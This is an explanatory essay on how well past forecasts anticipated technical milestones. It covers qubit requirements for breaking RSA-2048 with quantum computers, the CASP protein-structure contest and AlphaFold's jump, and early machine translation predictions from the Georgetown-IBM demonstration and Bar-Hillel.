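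Extrapolating from the jump between 15 and 21 would be a mistake, because the jump is so large only because 15 is exceptionally easy to factor. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) attributes it to exponential growth in the number of gates, but the point of Shor's method is to avoid exponential growth. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives a count of roughly 0.3n³ Toffoli gates (three-qubit operations that dominate the running time) for a number n bits long, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

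A forecaster who follows this measure should expect it to stay flat for a long time and then rise rapidly once error correction works well, much as NIF's gain stayed tiny until ignition. Gidney recommends watching whether surface codes become more reliable as they grow and whether engineers solve the main problems of scaling up, such as replacing atoms that escape during a computation.

### Sevilla and Riedel's forecast

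Sevilla and Riedel made the most explicit attempt to extrapolate from existing machines to a useful one. They collected 52 quantum computers announced between 2003 and mid-2020, and found error rates for 40 of them. They combined qubit count and error rate into one number, the generalized logical qubit, by dividing a machine's physical qubits by the number needed for one logical qubit at that machine's error rate. The score can be a fraction, and the best machine of 2019 scored 0.0063. They treated a score of 1 as the threshold for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, meaning computation that keeps working despite hardware errors, and 4,100 as the threshold for breaking RSA-2048 encryption.

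The formula gives a value only for machines with error rates below 1 percent, and the 12 that qualified were too few to extrapolate from. The researchers instead extrapolated qubit count and error rate separately, using 39 data points for superconducting machines from 2007 onward. For each measure, they kept only the record-setting results and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. They then put the values from the two lines into the formula. To see how much the answer depended on particular machines, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

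The middle forecast put proof-of-concept fault tolerance in early 2030, with a 90 percent range from early 2026 to early 2033. For RSA-2048 it was early 2050, with a range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. The headline claims come from the early ends of these ranges: a chance below 5 percent of the first milestone before 2026, and below 5 percent of the second before 2039. (The paper's conclusion gives 2024 for the first date, but its abstract and results give 2026.)

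Sevilla and Riedel considered the model optimistic because it followed only the best results, ignored the trade-off between size and quality, and assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, which many engineers doubt. They did not present these figures as their own beliefs. Using only data from 2014 onward gave much earlier dates.

The data were also very thin. A typical resample contained 11 record qubit counts and only 6 record error rates, though the forecast reached to the 2050s. Sevilla and Riedel tested the method by forecasting the scores of 2016 to 2019 from earlier data, and report that the outcome fell inside the 90 percent range in nine of ten tests. But the ten tests covered only four different outcomes, and some of the ranges were very wide. The range for 2019 based on data up to 2015 ran from 0.0000004 to 0.16, a factor of about 400,000. Sevilla and Riedel would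 have preferred Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, but had too little data to use it.

### Had the first milestone arrived by the end of 2025?

The condition in the written rule had not been met. Even at a gate error rate of 0.1 percent, one generalized logical qubit takes 3,969 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) reports that the most advanced processors still had at most a few hundred in March 2026. A machine with 300 physical qubits at that error rate would score 0.08 generalized logical qubits.

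Superconducting machines had arguably reached Sevilla and Riedel's first milestone, by the ordinary meaning of its words. In 2024 a Google team built a surface-code logical qubit in three sizes on a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, and each increase in size roughly halved the logical error rate, as expected from the theory of error correction. Sevilla and Riedel at one point describe the milestone as proof-of-concept quantum error correction, which fits the Google result well. Their term "fault-tolerant computation" fits it less well, because the logical qubit stored information and did not run a program. Other teams had run error-corrected programs on machines that use atoms as qubits, but the forecast concerned superconductors.

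The two answers differ because a score of 1 requires a logical qubit good enough for 10¹⁸ operations, while a demonstration only has to show that a larger code beats a smaller one, which takes a small fraction of the hardware. The forecast was correct under its resolution criteria, but those criteria poorly described the event people were waiting for. Someone who read "under 5 percent before 2026" as a forecast of the first convincing error correction would have been surprised in 2024. One such surprise does not discredit a 5 percent forecast, but it is a reason to suspect that the model's predictions were less optimistic than Sevilla and Riedel thought.

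### The threshold moves too

A stronger reason is that they held the requirement for RSA-2048 fixed. Their 4,100 logical qubits require 16 million physical qubits at a gate error rate of 0.1 percent, close to the 20 million that Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney made the same hardware assumptions as in 2019 and estimated about 900,000, which he rounded up to a million.

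A twentyfold fall equals 4.3 halvings. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every two years, engineers would need about 8.6 years to make the same progress by building larger machines. The effect on Sevilla and Riedel's forecast is similar. Their middle dates imply 12 doublings in the 20 years between 1 and 4,100 generalized logical qubits. At that rate, an 18-fold lower requirement, from 16 million to 900,000, would bring the middle date for RSA-2048 forward by about seven years, to about 2043.

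Gidney made most of the saving by changing the arithmetic and the storage. Earlier methods held numbers thousands of bits long in the machine's working memory. Gidney's method, which builds on work by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, instead uses remainders after division by many small primes. Each remainder takes up only about 21 bits, and the method needs 1,399 logical qubits. At any moment 1,280 of those qubits are idle, and a denser code stores each idle one in 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one.

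Much of this gain came from accepting a longer running time. The 2019 design would finish in eight hours and the 2025 design in about five days. Multiplying qubits by hours gives 160 million for the first and about 107 million for the second, a drop of only a third. The number of qubits needed to break a key at all fell twentyfold, but Gidney's estimate does not show nearly as large a fall in the number needed to break one within a day.

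Suppose today's best machine has 250 usable qubits and the target needs a million. The gap is 12 doublings, which would take 24 years at one doubling every two years. If the requirement also kept halving every 1.4 years, as it did between 2019 and 2025, machines would reach it in about 10 years. But Gidney sees no way to cut the requirement another tenfold without changing the assumptions about hardware. A tenfold cut would save less than seven years, so if he is right, the wait would be at least 17 years. All three estimates start from the same qubit count, and a forecaster has to choose among them by judging how much the algorithms can still improve.

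### The estimates of 2026

Several teams published lower estimates in 2026, mostly by assuming different hardware. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, replaced the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires links between qubits that are not neighbors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a kind of superconducting qubit in which one of the two basic types of error almost never occurs. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, kept Gidney's hardware assumptions and improved the program.

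| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with links to neighbors, 0.1% gate error |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% error, longer links |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | One type of error almost absent |
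| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as Gidney |

Designs that use atoms need even fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* gives its minimum in the title, but atomic machines are slow. With 26,000 qubits, they might take a few days to break an elliptic-curve key, a shorter kind of key that protects most cryptocurrencies. RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) argues for a larger and more balanced machine. It also traces the fall in estimates from about a billion qubits in 2010 to a million in 2025, although the older estimates assumed quite different hardware.

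The Pinnacle and cat-qubit designs need fewer qubits, but each qubit must be better or more complex, so a forecaster should not simply take the lowest number. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, note that the Pinnacle design needs up to ten links per qubit, in a layout that does not fit on a flat chip, and that nobody has yet found an efficient way to decode its error checks. They think a larger machine with simple links is probably easier to build. The cat-qubit estimate nearly doubles, to 45,000, if the suppressed type of error happens once an hour instead of once a century.

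The requirement could also be higher than the published figures. Gidney's estimate assumes that every qubit on the grid works. Real chips contain defective qubits, and working around them takes extra ones, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

The number of qubits needed also depends on the task. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take minutes and require fewer than 500,000 qubits on the same kind of hardware that Gidney assumed. Some scientific problems may need far fewer. Webster and colleagues estimate that one simulation of interacting electrons, which ordinary computers cannot run, would need 58,000 qubits with their codes, compared with 940,000 for an earlier design. A "useful" quantum computer could arrive years before one that breaks RSA-2048, depending on which use a forecaster has in mind.

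Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow the threshold. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to keep attackers from using them, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist and have the stated size. If other teams keep their improvements entirely secret, public estimates will lag behind the true requirement by an unknown amount.

### What experts and companies expected

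The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) described a large error-corrected machine as apparently "far off". It proposed milestones to watch instead of predicting when one would arrive. It did, however, call the arrival of a machine able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade "highly unexpected", in a passage quoted by Sevilla and Riedel. With a little over two years of that decade left, that judgment looks safe.

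The experts Piani and Mosca surveyed that year for the Global Risk Institute were more willing to name dates. Sevilla and Riedel report that 22.7 percent thought quantum computers were likely or highly likely to break RSA-2048 by 2030, and 50 percent thought so for 2035. These figures are shares of experts, so they do not imply a 50 percent chance by 2035. Sevilla and Riedel call their own results "broadly comparable", which seems generous, because half of the experts considered the event likely by 2035 while the model gave it less than a 5 percent chance by 2039. The experts may have been too hopeful about hardware. They may also have correctly expected the requirement to fall, which the model did not allow for.

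Company roadmaps point to dates closer to those of the experts. In *The future of computing is quantum-centric*, updated in March 2026, IBM promises a machine called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits and programs of 100 million gates, and another called Blue Jay in 2033 or later, with programs of a billion gates. Gidney's design needs seven times as many logical qubits as Starling would have, and each of its nine or so runs needs about 700 million Toffoli gates, each made from several simpler gates. Starling would therefore fall well short of breaking RSA-2048, but Blue Jay's gate count would be within about a factor of ten of what the design needs. Taken at face value, the roadmap suggests that the target will be reached in the middle or late 2030s. However, the roadmap is also a sales document, and IBM has not built either machine.

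For people who have to protect data, the early end of a forecast matters more than the middle. Gidney agrees with a draft US government plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. He does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but prefers that security not depend on progress being slow. The moving threshold most undermines the early end of the Sevilla–Riedel forecast, its figure of 5 percent by 2039.

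### The case that it will never work

Some skeptics think all of these dates are wrong because no large quantum computer will ever work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has argued that the state of a machine with 1,000 qubits involves about 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities, far more than there are particles in the visible universe, and that nobody could control so many. The usual answer is that engineers need to control only the qubits and gates, whose number grows in proportion to the machine's size, and that error-correction checks turn small continuous drifts into distinct errors that a computer can identify and undo.

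The mathematician Gil Kalai makes a different argument. He argues that errors in interacting quantum systems are correlated in ways that the standard theory understates, and that the effort needed to keep them low enough will become unmanageable as machines get larger. He therefore expected that good logical qubits would be unachievable. Google's 2024 result is direct evidence against that expectation, because the largest of the three codes was the most reliable. If correlated noise had dominated at that scale, enlarging the code would have helped little or made things worse.

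The result covers about 100 qubits and does not show what happens with a million. In the same experiments, the Google team pushed a simpler code to much lower error rates and found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. The skeptical blogger amithagar argues that such bursts, which cosmic rays can cause, will keep logical error rates from falling much below 10⁻¹⁰. If so, factoring as now planned would fail. One run of Gidney's program lasts about 12 hours and involves 6.9 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail, so an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would produce about 7,000 errors per run. Gidney assumes a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, at which 93 percent of runs would have no errors.

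The same blogger raises two more problems of scale. A machine with 100 qubits needs a full recalibration about once a day, which takes up to two hours, and the blogger argues that recalibration could never keep up with 1,000 qubits. Current superconducting machines also take about 60 microseconds to interpret their error checks, while Gidney assumes that the control system can react in 10 microseconds. A slow response mainly lengthens the computation, unless the backlog keeps growing. The recalibration problem and the error bursts are more serious, and neither appears in a count of qubits or an average gate error rate. A forecaster can get early evidence on whether the skeptics are right by watching how long a logical qubit survives as the code around it grows, and whether the improvement stops near an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

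## Did anything give warning that protein structure prediction would be solved?

Proteins are chains of molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape can take years. In November 2020 AlphaFold2, an AI system built by DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Protein researchers, unlike quantum researchers, had one score that nearly all of them accepted. Anyone following that score in 2018 had good reason to expect a solution in the 2020s, but not as early as 2020.

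### Three problems with one name

People use "the protein folding problem" to mean three questions. The first is what the folding code is, meaning the physical rules by which a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape. The second is how the protein folds, and especially how it folds so fast. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The third, structure prediction, is how to compute the final shape from the sequence by any method that works.

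Researchers can predict a protein's structure without understanding how its sequence determines that structure or how the protein folds, much as sailors could predict tides from old records before anyone understood gravity. The contest that forecasters followed tests only structure prediction.

### The contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did much worse in real use. Some may have tested their methods on proteins whose structures they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland therefore started a biennial blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, and publish only the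 sequences. Competitors usually have three weeks to submit models. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structures without knowing who made which model.

The main score is GDT_TS. Assessors lay the model over the measured structure and check how far each amino acid is from its true position. P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the width of a small atom), and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms:

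GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a model places 30 of them within 1 ångström of their true positions, 50 within 2, 80 within 4 and all 100 within 8. Its score is (30 + 50 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 65. Random models score about 20. On Lupas and colleagues' rough scale, the overall shape is right at about 50, the details are increasingly right above 80, and a model above 95 is as accurate as one built from laboratory data.

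Very different models can have the same score. A model that places half the amino acids perfectly and the rest more than 8 ångströms away scores 50, and so does a model that places every amino acid 3 ångströms away. Assessors also use a stricter version, GDT_HA, which halves all four distances. The first model still scores 50 on it, but the second scores 25.

### A long flat stretch and a jump

Hard targets are proteins that have no detectable relative with a known structure. For easier targets, competitors can start from a relative's structure, so hard targets are the better test of prediction. The scores below come from Lupas and colleagues, AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) and Fortune's *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (2020).

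| Contest | Best group's score on hard targets | Next-best group |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Close to random (about 20) | Close to random |
| 2002 to 2012 | Low and nearly flat | Usually close behind |
| 2014 | Slightly higher | Usually close behind |
| 2016 | About 40 | Usually close behind |
| 2018 | 58 (AlphaFold) | About 52 |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold2) | About 61 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the proteins change from one contest to the next, and the 2018 figure is an average while the 2020 figure is a median. The jump in 2020 is far too large to come from these inconsistencies, and the organizers found that year's proteins harder than those of the previous few contests.

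The best median score over all targets, easy and hard, also stagnated after rising from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Crow reports in *Go with the fold* that researchers were close to abandoning the contest before 2014.

### What extending the curve would have predicted

A forecaster who fitted a line to the whole period from 2002 to 2016 would have expected very little progress by 2020. Using only the most recent contests would have given a much better forecast. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in 2018, found in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold gained 18 points, so the earlier pace was about 10 points per contest. At that pace, a score of 40 in 2016 would have risen to 50 in 2018, 60 in 2020 and 90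 in 2026.

The next-best groups scored about 52 and 61, so this forecast would have been nearly right for everyone except DeepMind. That comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because DeepMind had explained its first system at the 2018 conference, and by 2020 other groups had built on it. A forecaster in 2016 would also have had little reason to expect the new pace to continue, because most of the gain since 2012 had come in a single contest.

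After 2018 the curve was steeper. Another 18 points per contest would have meant 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022, so a forecaster who assumed this rate would have expected the score to reach 87 one contest later than it did. AlphaFold had raised the stricter score, GDT_HA, by 13 points, from about 27 to 40. Extending both lines to 100 shows how much the choice of score mattered, although no real model reaches 100 because the laboratory structures contain errors too. For the same models of the same proteins, GDT_TS would get there in 2023 and GDT_HA in 2028.

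### What people did predict

AlQuraishi made the clearest published forecast in a 2018 post. He wrote that if the trend continued, the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in four years, and that the problem could then be called solved for overall shape. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" the trend would continue without new ideas. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

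Other forecasts from the period add little to AlQuraishi's. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, automatic-ally (2018) used his post to estimate that a perfect score was about two more gains of AlphaFold's size away. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) gives the same score of 85 and the same wait of four years as he did. All three sources rely on the same chart, so they should count as roughly one forecast.

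That forecast was two years too late. Some people on Twitter still praised AlQuraishi for predicting the result, but he rejected the praise in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He had expected researchers to get overall shapes right by 2022, but not to get the details right, with scores above 90 for most targets, until the late 2020s. He had thought that getting the details right might even require simulating the physics of the molecule. Before the 2020 results came out, he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and he guessed that its median score over all targets was about 80, but it was 92.4.

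The ten-year estimate is weaker evidence than the four-year one, because AlQuraishi reported it only afterward. He remembered even his published forecast imprecisely, as somewhere between 70 and 90 when it had been "about 85". But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his mistake, and his guess of 80 suggests that he did think the last step was far off.

Crow reports that some more optimistic researchers thought a solution could come "pretty soon", which is too vague to check. After the 2018 contest, the team behind Foldit, a computer game in which players fold proteins, wrote in *AlphaFold* that the problem was "still far from" solved. This was a fair description of AlphaFold's models, but it didn't predict how long the remaining work would take.

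Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, do not show that anyone foresaw the jump. The site has a question on whether a breakthrough in protein structure prediction will come before 2031, but its 99 percent forecast dates from after AlphaFold2. *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) is a more useful example. It was about the 2022 contest, and 127 forecasters put the chance of a win for Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, at 90 percent. The answer was no, because DeepMind did not enter. An essayist on Metaculus had put the chance at only 40 percent, mainly because they thought Alphabet was as likely as not to stay away. A single outcome can't show which probability was better, but the essayist had identified the uncertainty that decided the result.

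### Signs that the score did not show

The best warning came from another measurement in the same contest, which was how well entrants could predict which amino acids touch in a folded protein. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Researchers can therefore compare many related proteins and infer that positions that have changed together touch. For decades this worked badly. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, and the early methods wrongly counted them as touching. From about 2010, researchers used statistical methods that analyzed all pairs at once and could separate direct from indirect links.

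The contest measured the share of each group's most confident predictions of contact between amino acids that were correct. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organizers' overview of the 2018 contest, reports that the best group's share had stayed at 20 percent or slightly more for many years. It rose to 47 percent in 2016, one of the largest improvements in any of the contest's measures, and to 70 percent in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks.

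A forecaster who knew this in 2016 had a reason to trust the recent trend over the long flat one. A list of correct contacts narrows down the possible shapes, and researchers could explain why the lists had improved. The better lists were not strictly an early warning, because the score on hard targets rose in the same contest. No one could have derived the size of the 2020 jump from them either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 to get the final structure right, rather than to predict contacts or distances and leave building the structure to a separate step.

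This approach, known as end-to-end training, was already public in 2018. AlQuraishi entered a program of this kind in that year's contest, but it did poorly, partly because it used less evolutionary information than its rivals. Lupas and colleagues consider end-to-end training an important part of AlphaFold2's success, although DeepMind's design was very different from AlQuraishi's. Anyone who ranked methods by their 2018 scores would have dismissed an important part of the solution.

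The growth of databases was easier to follow. Methods based on evolution need many related sequences, and the number of known sequences was growing exponentially. AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that waiting for data would not help, because new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate. According to the Metaculus essay, annual additions to the public archive rose from 2,938 structures in 2000 to 15,436 in 2020, though AlQuraishi may have meant only novel structures. Gradual growth in data helps explain why a solution became possible around this time, but it does not explain a 29-point gain in two years.

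A forecast based on the steps experts thought remained would have predicted the breakthrough too late. In 2008 the organizers added a category for refining rough models, because they assumed that nobody could reach atomic accuracy without representing the physical forces between atoms. Reviewing the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) conclude that this assumption was apparently wrong. None of the refined models approached the accuracy that AlphaFold2 had achieved directly.

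### The dispute over "solved"

In late 2020, Moult said that "in some sense, the problem is solved" (Nature, *After AlphaFold*). The organizers' overview limits the claim to single proteins, and the assessor Nick Grishin put "solve" in quotation marks on his conference slides (2020). DeepMind (2020) left out these qualifications and wrote that the organizers had recognized AlphaFold as a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge.

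The assessors had good evidence for single chains. About two thirds of the targets had a model that rivaled the laboratory structure in accuracy, nearly always from AlphaFold2. Only five of AlphaFold2's 93 models scored below 70. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, and the competitors had not been given the other parts. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which often captures flexible molecules. For one of these, the best computed models fitted the experimental data better than the laboratory's own structure did, so a low score at this level of accuracy could reflect an error in the laboratory's structure.

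Lupas and colleagues also had a test that did not depend on the score. They had X-ray data for a protein from a microbe's cell membrane, but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. With AlphaFold2's models, which scored about 80, they solved it readily. The next-best models scored about 55 and were too inaccurate to be much use for this. When the assessors first saw the anonymous results, Grishin had remarked that the group behind them either was close to solving the problem or had cheated. The group could not have cheated on this protein, because there was no known structure to copy.

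One objection is that AlphaFold2 relies on related sequences, while a real chain folds without them. Another is that a prediction is not an explanation. Lupas and colleagues dismiss both as semantics. They seem right about structure prediction, where any reliable method counts, but not about the folding code, where people want an explanation. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) makes a similar distinction, crediting AlphaFold2 with solving one part of the problem, though not in the way a scientist would. The dependence on stored data also remains. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose AI agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately without them.

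AlQuraishi calls single-chain structure prediction solved because he thinks the remaining special cases are engineering problems, in which experts know what pieces they need. He excludes the folding process, which he says could take 5, 10 or 100 years to understand. Lupas and colleagues write that a protein's sequence also determines how it moves and which partners it recognizes, neither of which AlphaFold2 predicted. Mantic's question *Will the protein folding problem be essentially solved before 2040?* sets a stricter standard for the whole problem, requiring a detailed understanding of the folding code and process as well as predictions more accurate than AlphaFold2's.

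The solution could also be dated to 2018. The organizers' overview of that year's contest said that the new methods "essentially" solved the prediction of a single protein's overall fold, provided that enough related sequences were known. AlQuraishi wrote of the same results that the problem was not solved. The organizers meant the overall fold, which is right at a score of about 50, while AlQuraishi wanted a score of about 85. Whether a forecast of "solved by 2018" was right would have depended on the threshold in its resolution criteria, as with ignition at the National Ignition Facility.

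### Complexes, RNA and the plateau of 2024

Most proteins work in complexes with other molecules, but predictions of these complexes improved little in the 2020 contest. The organizers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, nevertheless expected more progress in the next one, for three reasons. Better models of the individual proteins would make it easier to fit them together, deep learning had only begun to be useful for the surfaces where proteins meet, and one group had already applied its single-protein methods to complexes. CASP (2026) describes a large increase in the accuracy of predicted complexes in 2022, as they had expected. Extrapolating from earlier results would have missed this gain. The organizers anticipated it by considering what these predictions depend on, although they gave no probability or expected score.

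The 2024 results were less encouraging. Predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve in overall shape. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors got the fold of every target right, though they still had trouble with irregular regions and with chains that change shape when they bind to others. For complexes, the best groups clearly outperformed AlphaFold run on its standard settings. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* attributes this to better-prepared inputs and to generating and sorting very large numbers of candidate models. CASP's organizers think performance may have reached a plateau.

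The contest's organizers chose the 2026 categories to target the remaining weaknesses. These include antibodies bound to their targets, which they call a major failure area, and proteins bound to small drug-like molecules. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods in 2024, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. The contest now also tests predictions of the different shapes one molecule can take, but it still does not test predictions of the process by which a chain folds.

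The 2026 conference opened in Rome on November 30. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several existing kinds of prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their predicted structures. Mao and Yang give only rankings, which compare teams with each other and so don't show whether the plateau has ended.

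## How did forecasts of machine translation turn out?

Researchers were forecasting machine translation by the early 1950s, about half a century before they had a widely used automatic score for it. Protein researchers could check a predicted shape against a measured one, but a sentence has many correct translations, and experts disagree about how good each one is. The early forecasters therefore described what they expected in words, and much of the later argument about who was right is about what those words meant. "Translation" could mean a rough version that gives a reader the gist, a draft for a professional to correct, or a text as good as a skilled translator's, and machines did not reach these levels at the same time.

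### What the makers of the 1954 demonstration predicted

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how the system translated Russian into English. Its dictionary held 250 stems, endings and words, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules used code numbers on neighboring entries to choose between equivalents and arrange the words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the computer check the ending that came next. The code for *-a* selected "angle", and the code for *-ya* selected "coal". Another rule then translated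 the ending as "of" and placed it before the noun.

The Georgetown linguists had chosen the sentences carefully. The 49 on record include no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and the English equivalents read well in those sentences. The demonstration showed that a computer could apply such rules, but not how many the rest of Russian would need.

*The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins 1994) reprints two of the newspaper reports, which include the makers' predictions. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a computer designed for translation within three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars believed they could complete the linguistic part by then. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that "five, perhaps three, years hence", electronic translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might "well be an accomplished fact". He added that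 nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other.

Dostert's statement was hedged and covered only parts of some languages, but retellings often turn it into a promise that machine translation would be solved within five years. The exaggeration began within days. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate "all languages with equal aplomb" within a few years. According to the *New York Herald Tribune*, 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, but Hutchins notes that nobody knows whether Dostert put it that way.

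Even the mild version of Dostert's forecast is hard to score, because he did not say how good the translations would be. By January 1959, when his five years ran out, no translation center was using computers. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reports that Georgetown had installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a Euratom laboratory in Italy by about 1963. On a generous reading, Dostert was four or five years too optimistic.

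### Bar-Hillel's list of missing parts

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the best-known skeptic of machine translation, was also one of the first people to work on it, starting at MIT in 1951. He wrote his survey of the field, Bar-Hillel (1951), *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, in January 1952, but it appeared in a journal volume dated 1951. He concluded that fully automatic, accurate translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future", because no method existed for choosing among the meanings of a word. A machine would need either the frequencies of word sequences, which would probably number in the billions for pairs of German words alone, or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to develop.

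A year later, Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, described the requirement as trillions of bits of storage, programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. This was a very good list. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits and gets its abilities by learning. But forecasters could not have derived a date from the list, because although they could in principle have extrapolated the cost of storage, they had no comparable curve for learning.

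Bar-Hillel did expect "substantial achievements" within a decade. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he argued that a machine and a human editor working together could already produce accurate translations in restricted fields. He set learning machines aside because research on them had only just begun.

Bar-Hillel hardened his position after visiting nearly all the American research groups in late 1958. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) called the aim of full automation unreasonable. His longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), reported that the field had grown from the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952 to between 200 and 250 in 1958, many of whom felt that a working system was close. He now believed he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only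 in the near future but altogether".

In the same survey, Bar-Hillel did not believe that machines unable to learn would ever consistently translate well, which left open what learning machines might do. Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) nearly ruled that possibility out. He called speculation about learning machines premature at best and wrote that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His claims had become stronger over the decade but not more accurate, and the best of them was the one from 1952. By 1971 he emphasized more that "high quality" has no single meaning, because a translation good enough for one reader may be useless to another.

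### "The box was in the pen"

The near-proof is a short appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960), *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. A boy named John is looking for his toy box and finds it. "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. The argument runs as follows:

1. A translator has to decide which kind of pen the writer means, because other languages generally have different words for the two.
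2. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding words settle the question, even if the machine can process the whole paragraph or book.
3. Human readers settle it by knowing the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
4. A computer could use such knowledge only if people supplied it with a universal encyclopedia and a way to draw conclusions from it, which is hopeless.
5. Sentences like this occur at least sometimes in the texts people want translated.

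A fully automatic system will therefore sometimes fail where a qualified translator would not, and anyone who promises human quality needs an editor.

Bar-Hillel's point about surrounding words was a reply to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a word becomes unambiguous if one can see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of an intelligent reader. He defended the claim about encyclopedias by observing that someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. Nobody can store all these facts, so a machine would have to infer them. Macklovitch (1995) similarly argues that knowing the sizes in the pen example is not enough without the ability to reason about what can fit inside what.

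Later systems disproved the assumption that people would have to write down the knowledge translation requires. Around 1990, IBM researchers built programs that estimated translation probabilities from existing translations, such as the proceedings of Canada's parliament. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and many researchers now start from general language models. A network trained on enough text learns a good deal about boxes and pens without anyone entering their sizes. Bar-Hillel's 1960 warning against expecting much from statistics was sensible for the computers of the time but a poor guide to the long run.

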